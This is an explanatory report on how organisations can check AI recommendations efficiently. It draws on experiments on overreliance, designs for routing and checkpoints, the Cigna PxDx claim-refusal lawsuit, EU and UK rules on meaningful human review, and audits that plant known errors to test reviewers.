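| Enjoyment | Many items opened with no attempt to narrow them down | Would you have liked to finish sooner? |

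A shortlist, where people save items they like while they keep looking, can give a clearer record of when they are searching and when they are choosing. An analyst could treat the time up to the last addition as searching and the rest as choosing between favourites. In *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance* (2015), people made their final choice from the shortlist in 215 of the 240 sessions that offered one. Offering a shortlist also changes the experience being measured, since average satisfaction was slightly higher with one (4.29) than without (4.15).

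Physiological measures may help distinguish strain from pleasure. Kounna (2024), in *Interplay of AI and Expert Advice*, used them to study the mental effort and emotions of 30 people on a simulated film site that showed suggestions from both an AI and experts. People adopted fewer recommendations when their mental effort was higher, the opposite of what would be expected if effort simply pushed people into accepting advice. Those working harder may have been weighing alternatives, or confusing suggestions may have been both tiring and easy to reject.

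Even a rejected recommendation needs interpreting. The Dagstuhl report describes research into why people ignore recommended films. Some reasons meant that the system should stop suggesting the film, while others meant that suggesting it again would be worthwhile. Satisfaction scores need similar care for experience products such as films, which people can judge only after trying them. A score collected at the moment of choice is only a forecast, so it is better to ask again after the person has seen the film and to record whether she finished it.

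## Designs that make checking cheaper

Once an organisation knows where its staff lose time, it can change what the software shows them, which cases it sends them, or what they must do to accept or reject a recommendation. Some designs shorten each check or reduce the number of checks, while others get people to check more. Much of the best evidence comes from fact-checking, where researchers know the right answers and can vary each part of the help separately.

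### Evidence without a verdict

An AI's verdict can replace a person's own judgement, while a quotation from a good source only saves her the search for it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this difference at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Google's chatbot's replies to real users. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker listed the factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers took the majority view of three trained raters as the right answer.

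The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on every sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict. On 280 sentences that share was 62% or less, and the fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of them. They divided online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the fact-checker, and each of the others saw a different selection of its output. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how often three of the groups were right about the 280 uncertain sentences.

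| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.) Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and misled them badly when it was wrong, so the benefit and harm nearly cancelled out. Quotations gave a smaller benefit but did no measurable harm.

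There is strong evidence that the full output caused overreliance, but the six-point overall gain from quotations is less certain. It was the only significant improvement among nine forms of help, so it could be due to chance.

Every form of help made people slower. People given only search results took the longest and were no more accurate, perhaps because they had the most to read. Ratings per hour give a rough idea of the delay. People working alone on all 1,918 sentences took about 2.4 minutes per rating. In a later session, people with quotations took about 4.1 minutes, but they saw only the sentences for which the AI's confidence was lower. Those sentences were harder, so the quotations probably added less than the 1.7-minute difference.

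The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at the task, and those without help judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output, including a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a design only on new staff may therefore adopt one that makes its experienced staff less accurate.

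### Explanations that people can check

In their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. A quotation also makes verification possible, because the reader can compare it with the sentence she is checking. But a summary of the AI's reasoning may misreport the evidence, so she has to check it against the sources.

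Jain and colleagues' results fit this argument only partly. When the AI was wrong, neither reasoning alone nor a verdict alone significantly lowered people's accuracy, although the result for a verdict alone was close to significance. Accuracy clearly fell when people saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score. Perhaps the supporting material made the verdict seem already checked.

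Another group saw two explanations, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These people did not adopt the AI's errors, but they also got no benefit when it was right. Their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of any group, though not significantly below that of people without help. The two explanations contained twice as much text as any other form of help, so many people may have ignored them.

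### Sending people only the uncertain cases

An organisation can also save time by leaving the AI's high-confidence answers unchecked. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. Several people rated each one, and the majority decided.

On all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and people's majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. Routing the uncertain sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, because on those sentences the majority answer was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Adding search results and quotations raised accuracy to 91.3%.

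Part of that last improvement may be due to practice, since the session was open to people who had taken part before. When practised workers rated the sentences, routing scored 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so a new set might give slightly worse results.

Routing doesn't catch errors in cases where the AI's confidence is high. By these figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that nobody checked, which is three quarters of the errors left in the 91.3% version. An organisation also needs people to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases, both to find such errors and to notice if the AI's confidence becomes less reliable.

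Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose the cut-off. Suppose an AI gives a statement the probability *x* of being true, and its probabilities are accurate on average. If the AI decides, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees *x* will classify the statement correctly. To make as few errors as possible, the organisation should let the AI decide when

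max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

To estimate *V*, the researchers paid 1,501 people to judge statements based on Wikipedia while seeing GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy considerably. When it put the probability at 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by agreeing with the AI. On these estimates, the AI should decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%.

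People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it was certain were true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. But they overruled it too often. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, since people gave the AI's probabilities roughly the right weight. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true.

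The researchers then tested five designs on 2,000 other people. The table compares them with leaving everything to the AI. Times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero seconds.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, every statement | Nothing | 73.3% | 0 s |
| People, every statement | No AI probability | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
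| People, every statement | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| People, every statement | One of three probabilities | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| People, uncertain statements only | No AI probability for each statement | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
| People, uncertain statements only | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

When people made all the decisions, seeing the AI's probability made them both faster and more accurate. A percentage takes far less time to read than a page of quotations, and people who saw one were less likely to consult other sources. Reducing the probabilities to three levels, low, middle and high, didn't make people slower or less accurate. Everyone in this study saw numbers, so it didn't test word labels like those in the cockpit study.

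Routing cut the time people spent by more than half and was more accurate than having them decide everything. Showing the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added almost nothing, because a probability near 50% gives people very little information. The second routing design sends people a wider range of statements, which explains part of the four-second difference between the two designs.

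### Asking for the person's own answer first

Some organisations can't let software decide a case alone, even when its confidence is high. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, point out that under EU data-protection law, job applicants can generally refuse a decision made by software alone. Where a person must decide, the software can withhold its recommendation until she has given her own answer. She then has to think about the case herself, and can compare the recommendation with her answer.

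Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these features reduced overreliance more than explanations did. The benefit was largest for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the features may help least with the staff most inclined to skip a check.

Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A manager who chose a design by surveying staff could therefore reject the one that helps them catch the most errors. But people don't always resent the extra work. Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which people who studied the applicants before seeing a computer's ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first.

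Answering first can't save time compared with working alone, as when doctors read scans before seeing the AI's results. The pharmacist would still need the five minutes that her full check takes. It would be faster to have the software compare her dose with its own and interrupt her only when they differ. If that happened in one case in ten, and those cases took eight minutes to settle, she would average 4.4 minutes per case instead of five or more. But nothing would alert her if she and the software made the same mistake.

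Committing to an answer also offers only partial protection, as the shoppers who gave up the better headphones showed.

Time pressure makes it more useful to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, but also harder to find time for it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which an AI's suggestion pulled people's answers towards it more strongly when they had little time to decide. An answer given beforehand isn't affected by the suggestion. But a pharmacist with a queue of patients might type in any plausible dose just to see the software's, which would take time without giving her a real second opinion.

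### Warning people about errors

A warning is easy to add and takes seconds to read. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether one changes what people do by asking 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. A computer dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five.

The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it had failed to recognise an academic title. The first screen didn't show these errors, so to find them participants had to open an applicant's overview, which led to detail pages on education, abilities and personality. They could also read a transcript of the applicant's chatbot conversation.

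One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasons. The table gives each group's averages.

| Measure | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
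|---|---|---|---|
| First job: time on overviews | 234 s | 121 s | 207 s |
| First job: time on detail pages | 48 s | 74 s | 55 s |
| First job: time on transcripts | 27 s | 36 s | 24 s |
| First job: clicks on all these pages | 42 | 58 | 48 |
| First job: correct choices out of five | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Second job: time on overviews | 285 s | 244 s | 269 s |
| Second job: time on detail pages | 44 s | 61 s | 48 s |
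| Second job: time on transcripts | 15 s | 32 s | 18 s |
| Second job: clicks on all these pages | 44 | 59 | 49 |
| Second job: correct choices out of five | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Participants who received the warning opened about 15 detail pages for the first job, compared with 8 for the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent significantly more time only on the transcripts, which contained none of the planted errors. They did not choose more of the right applicants than the other groups, but they rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. Telling people that they were responsible had no significant effect on their checking or their choices.

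The 121 seconds in the first row may be a misprint. If the figure is correct, warned participants spent about half as long on the overviews while clicking on them more often, yet the paper reports no significant difference in time for that job.

The experiment may have missed a benefit for two reasons. The groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also dropped four people for responding unusually fast in both tasks, who could have been the ones accepting the ratings without checking. Across all participants, those who spent more time on the overviews and detail pages chose better applicants, although this may be because careful people both read longer and choose better.

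Results from fact-checking also suggest that warnings do little to prevent overreliance. Jain and colleagues told every participant who had AI help that the AI could be wrong, and repeated the warning next to its output. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

The hiring experiment also varied the applicant summary on the first screen, showing some participants a single percentage for how well the applicant matched the job and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The percentage cut the time spent on that screen from 181 seconds to 106 for the first job, and from 106 to 63 for the second. Participants who saw the percentage checked the other pages about as much as those who saw separate ratings, and chose about as well. Kupfer and colleagues still advise against such condensed scores because they can hide errors.

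### Changing the cost of disagreeing

Software often makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. For example, accepting a recommended dose takes one click, while rejecting it may mean typing in another dose and giving a reason. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people, who checked tables from company reports to judge whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

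Half the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference was not significant in a fuller statistical model.

The extra step of correcting the figure seems to have discouraged both justified and unjustified rejections. Someone with a vague doubt may accept a figure because correcting it is a nuisance. But she may also look for the right figure and find that the AI's was correct.

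The similar totals depend on how often the AI was wrong. Only seven of the ten tables counted towards the results, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of those seven. If the AI were usually right, people would have many more chances to reject a correct figure, so requiring a correction would score higher on accuracy. It could still be the wrong choice if a missed error does far more damage than a needless correction.

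Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and a second group correct those the first rejects. Rejecting a figure is then as easy as accepting it, but the second group has to spend time on every correct figure that the first rejects by mistake.

An organisation could also require an extra step to accept a recommendation, such as clicking on the table cell that contains the figure. If the step takes ten seconds, 95 in 100 recommendations are right, and people judge them all correctly, it adds about 16 minutes per 100 cases. Requiring the same step for rejections instead would add less than a minute. The experiment didn't test such a step, so its effect on errors is unknown.

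Changing the buttons won't help people who can't recognise the error. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. People with a more favourable view of AI also missed more errors. The researchers had measured those views a week earlier and had no control over them, so this result reflects differences among the people checking.

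Paying people for accuracy made little difference either. Beck and colleagues offered an extra £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, with no meaningful effect. Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The offer slowed people down but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy or eliminate their overreliance on the full output. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, perhaps because anyone who tried hard enough could find the right exit.

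### Placing checkpoints in long tasks

An AI agent that fills a shopping cart or edits a photograph takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Most agents ask the user to check only the finished result. If it's wrong, she has to find the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it and wait while it redoes everything from there. She could avoid this long repair by checking every step, but that can take as long as doing the task herself.

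Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. For a stretch of steps that ends in a checkpoint, their model can be simplified to

expected time = confirming + chance of an error × (finding + correcting + redoing).

The researchers estimated how often each step goes wrong and how long each activity takes. Their software then worked backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that gave the lowest expected total time.

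Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. If she also checks after step 5, the agent has to redo only steps 2 to 5, and she waits 100 seconds less. If the mistake is at step 8 instead, the agent has to redo three steps either way, so the earlier check doesn't reduce the wait.

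The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The same kind of error occurred at a similar point both times.

Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time confirming in total, but less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to consider at once. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

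Zhou and colleagues measured time but not how many errors went undetected. Most participants thought that checkpoints reduced errors, but that is only their impression. The researchers also assume in their model that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly, which people don't. In their preliminary study with real agents, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Someone who approves a faulty step at a checkpoint will later start searching after that step and may spend a long time looking in the wrong place.

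The time saving also depends on how often the agent fails. The model was built on the assumption that only about a third of tasks would be completed without a mistake. The 13.5% saving appears to come entirely from runs with a planted error, and checkpoints can only add time to runs without one.

If that added time is about 12 seconds, as it was for late errors, the same checkpoints would save time overall only when more than about a quarter of runs contained an error. A reliable agent therefore needs fewer checkpoints, and Zhou and colleagues' model can schedule fewer as the estimated error rate falls. The researchers suggest that future versions could require a check for any step that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file, however reliable the agent is.

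### A worked choice

A publisher with 1,000 statements like those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could let the AI classify all of them or send people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability. The experiment gives the errors and time for each design.

| Per 1,000 statements | AI decides everything | People decide the uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 267 | 251 |
| People's time | None | 5.6 hours |

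Routing prevents 16 errors and takes 5.6 hours, or about 21 minutes per error. Allowing for chance in the accuracy figures, the true time per error could be roughly 17 to 28 minutes. The publisher should leave sports statistics to the AI if a wrong one takes five minutes to correct, but have a person check claims about living people if a false one leads to days of complaints and legal letters.

Not showing people the AI's probability and sending them a slightly narrower range of statements could save about an hour. Based on the experiment's figures, two more errors would get through, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The simpler design is better unless preventing an error is worth much more than half an hour of people's time.

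A newer AI changes how many statements people check and how many errors they prevent more than it changes the time spent per prevented error. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. Routing would send people only 139 of every 1,000 statements and prevent about four errors. At the 44 seconds people spent on each uncertain statement in the experiment, checking them would take 1.7 hours, or about 25 minutes per prevented error.

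This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The four errors are also uncertain because some of the answers used for scoring are wrong or unclear. The researchers examined 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes and found this problem in 12 of them.

If the publisher still wants a person to decide every statement, with the new model's probability on the screen, the researchers predict 83.0% accuracy, which is about 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than the AI would make alone.

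## Judging from the clock whether a reviewer really checked

An organisation that has a person approve every recommendation may have to show a court or regulator that the person really reviewed them. The main evidence is often the software's log of when each case was opened and closed. A very short time can show that the reviewer didn't read the file, but a long time is much weaker evidence that they did.

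### The Cigna case

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna lists certain tests and treatments along with the diagnoses for which it considers each medically necessary. Software compares incoming claims with the list and pays those that match. It passes the rest to company doctors, known as medical directors, who sign the refusals.

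According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 claims in ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

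Proper checks would have removed much of the financial reason for refusing these claims. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about as much, so Cigna had simply been paying for them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review of each claim would have cost.

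The patient bears the cost of a wrong refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Cigna also said that refusals through PxDx are less than 1% of all its claims, that patients have already been treated by the time a claim is refused, and that their doctors can resubmit it with a corrected code. Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that claims without a match go to a doctor for individual review, at most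 50 at a time.

Most of this reply is irrelevant to how carefully the doctors looked. The 94% are claims that no doctor needed to see, so that figure can't show how well doctors reviewed the other 6%. The limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't rule out very fast approval either, since a doctor spending 1.2 seconds per claim would finish a full batch in one minute.

Cigna addressed the timing more directly in court, where it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). It said that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what a review should include. A doctor can compare two codes in a moment, but the software has already done that. The doctor adds more by looking for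 a medical reason to make an exception, which usually means opening the patient's record, and former employees said the doctors didn't open it.

### The lawsuit so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, hoping to represent everyone whose claims it had refused through its PxDx system. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the patients themselves said doctors were using PxDx.

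In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument, holding that the plans' wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients could therefore go ahead with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms. At that stage the court had to take the patients' factual allegations about the review as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the doctors took 1.2 seconds.

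The patients lost on other points. The court dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. It also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six named patients. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and there were no such letters for these three.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Another patient left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two of the original six. By the time of the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its staff jointly with lawyers from a similar case in Connecticut.

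The parties proposed that the patients ask by October 29, 2026 to represent a wider class, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. As of that August filing, the California court had not decided how long the doctors spent on each claim or whether that was long enough.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

The ruling was based on a promise in the insurance plans, but insurers must also follow state laws on how they review claims. California requires a licensed physician to make refusals on medical grounds, and Maryland requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible. Maryland officials told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying. Neither requirement specifies how long a review must take.

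The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 sets no minimum time for overseeing a system or confirming a match.

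These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them less than a week before that date (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply are unfinished.

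*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that supply AI systems and poorly covering design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Experimental evidence supports this concern, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced their bias but did not eliminate it. Awareness also doesn't help a reviewer whose manager allows her four seconds per case.

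Data protection law already applies, and it matters most when a company uses a person's click to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, counts a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a company can't escape the rules by adding an employee who approves everything.

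Britain recently relaxed the rules themselves. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, since February 5, 2026 organisations have had more freedom to make such decisions by machine alone, provided they put safeguards in place. But they still need to know which of their decisions count. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises the ICO's draft test for meaningful involvement, under which a reviewer must:

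- see the decision while it can still be changed
- have the power to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data into account.

Inside Privacy, a legal blog, adds that designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens before any real case arrives. None of these criteria specifies a minimum review time.

Companies often misjudge whether they meet the test. After speaking to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions (quoted in Chambers). A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the UK rules by LOTI and Shoosmiths, advises organisations to keep up with the guidance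 and case law because both are still developing.

Even without a legal minimum review time, a time log is relevant evidence, because a reviewer can't consider the data in a file in less time than she needs to find and read it.

### Comparing the log with the shortest possible review

An analyst can start by estimating the minimum time a real check takes. One way is to give experienced reviewers some typical files, ask them to work as fast as they can, and then question them about the contents. The shortest time in which anyone still answers correctly is a reasonable minimum. It should include the time the software takes to load the record, and it should be higher for complex cases than for simple ones.

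Suppose the floor for a simple insurance claim is 15 seconds. Even an average can then be revealing if it is low enough, because a few long reviews would push it up. The share of cases that took at least the floor time can't be higher than

average time ÷ floor.

If ProPublica's average of 1.2 seconds per refusal is right, at most 8% (1.2 ÷ 15) of the 300,000 refusals could have taken 15 seconds or more, however the doctors divided their time. At least 92% therefore took less than 15 seconds each, and at least 96% took less than 30 seconds.

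A higher average is much less informative. One reviewer might spend 30 seconds on every claim, while another spends 3 seconds on nine claims out of ten and 273 seconds on the tenth. Both average 30 seconds, but the second falls below the floor on 90% of her claims. The analyst therefore needs the whole distribution of times, including the shortest. The distribution may have two peaks, as it did when students had to agree or disagree with an accurate aid.

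Batch approvals need separate treatment. A doctor might read 50 claims on one screen for ten minutes and then approve them all with one click. If the log recorded only the time between approvals, it would show one very long review and 49 instant ones. Dividing the ten minutes by 50 gives 12 seconds per claim, which is a fairer figure to compare with the floor.

The analyst should also look at how often reviewers override the software. A low rate proves nothing by itself, because there is little to override if the software is nearly always right. But if independent experts recheck a random sample of cases and estimate the software's error rate, then

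share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers override it in 0.2%, they catch at most one error in ten. Some overrides will be mistakes, so the true share is probably lower.

Appeals are a poor substitute for this kind of audit. In a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, members of Congress wrote that about 80% of one group of prior-authorisation refusals had been reversed, and suggested that PxDx might be producing wrong refusals too. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of refusals that are wrong. A low appeal rate wouldn't show that the refusals were right either. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, and many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than fight.

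### Why time alone proves little

A reviewer can spend less than the minimum time needed to read the record and still be right. Someone who has handled thousands of similar claims may know which line matters and read nothing else. Her review times alone can't distinguish her from a colleague who reads nothing.

Times above the floor are even weaker evidence, because a screen can be open while the reviewer isn't checking anything. The reviewer could be answering email, waiting for a page to load or, like some people in the life-support simulation, looking at the information without taking it in.

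An organisation could respond by disabling the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds. For 300,000 claims, this would raise the total time from 100 hours to at least 2,500. Some reviewers might use the extra time to read, but others would wait for the button or work on something else. The log would then show at least 30 seconds for every claim, and the analyst could no longer pick out the reviewers who had read nothing.

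Speed targets distort the log in the opposite direction. A 2024 ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, described dashboards on which Cigna listed expected handling times for its medical directors. These included four minutes for a prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment) and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. A doctor named Day recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. When managers judge reviewers by such targets, the logged times may reflect reviewers' attempts to meet them more than how long a proper review takes.

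### Planting known errors

A stronger test is to mix some recommendations known to be wrong into the ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches. Most of the experiments in the earlier sections used such recommendations, and employers can too.

An insurer could take past claims that a panel of doctors agreed it should pay, change the names and dates, and attach a recommendation to refuse each one. It would add these claims at random to the reviewers' queues and block any refusal letters. Reviewers should know about the test but be unable to tell which claims are planted.

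Suppose three reviewers each handle 3,000 recommended refusals a month, 60 of them planted. Suppose also that an audit has found the software wrong in 2% of ordinary cases, and that the floor for review time is 15 seconds.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per claim | 2 s | 6 s | 45 s |
| Planted errors caught | 1 of 60 (2%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
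| 95% confidence interval | 0% to 9% | 74% to 92% | 29% to 53% |
| Correct refusals overturned | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Estimated escaped errors per 1,000 ordinary claims | 19.7 | 3 | 12 |

The last row is the software's 20 errors per 1,000 claims multiplied by the share of planted errors that each reviewer missed. The test shows that A approves almost everything, while B catches over twice as many errors as C in less than a seventh of the time. A manager judging by the clock would rightly suspect A, but would also suspect B and hold up C as the model. B has probably learned where to look, so the 15-second floor was too high for her.

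A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation, so the comparison also includes the share of correct refusals overturned. B and C overturn correct refusals equally often, so B's better score doesn't come from being more willing to reject recommendations.

Time logs are more useful when combined with this test. If C had the patient's record open on most of the claims where she missed the error, telling her to check more would probably do little, and she may need training or a clearer display. If she left the record closed, the problem is that she skipped the check, and the insurer should find out whether the record takes too long to open.

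A few planted errors are enough to detect a reviewer who checks almost nothing. A reviewer who misses ten out of ten very probably catches fewer than 26% of such errors (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Comparing two reasonably careful reviewers takes far more planted errors, but they take little time to review. Even C would spend only about 45 minutes a month on her 60 planted claims.

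A catch rate measured with planted errors applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Suppose a company's reviewers, like the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment, catch 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that require an understanding of the reporting rules. If the company planted only mistyped figures, it would measure a catch rate of 82%, but the true rate would be about 57% if its real errors were split evenly between the two kinds.

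Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful than usual. In the example, it raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 4%, and more frequent errors justify longer checks. The measured catch rate may therefore hold only during the test. An organisation could disturb the work less by planting fewer errors, but it would need a longer test to get a clear result.

For a system like PxDx, the insurer would need to plant two kinds of error: cases where the codes match but the software reports a mismatch, and cases where the codes don't match but the patient's record contains a good medical reason for the test. Doctors who caught the first kind but missed the second would be checking the software's matching without considering the patient. If their screen showed only the codes and the coverage policy, they could not catch the second kind no matter how long they looked.
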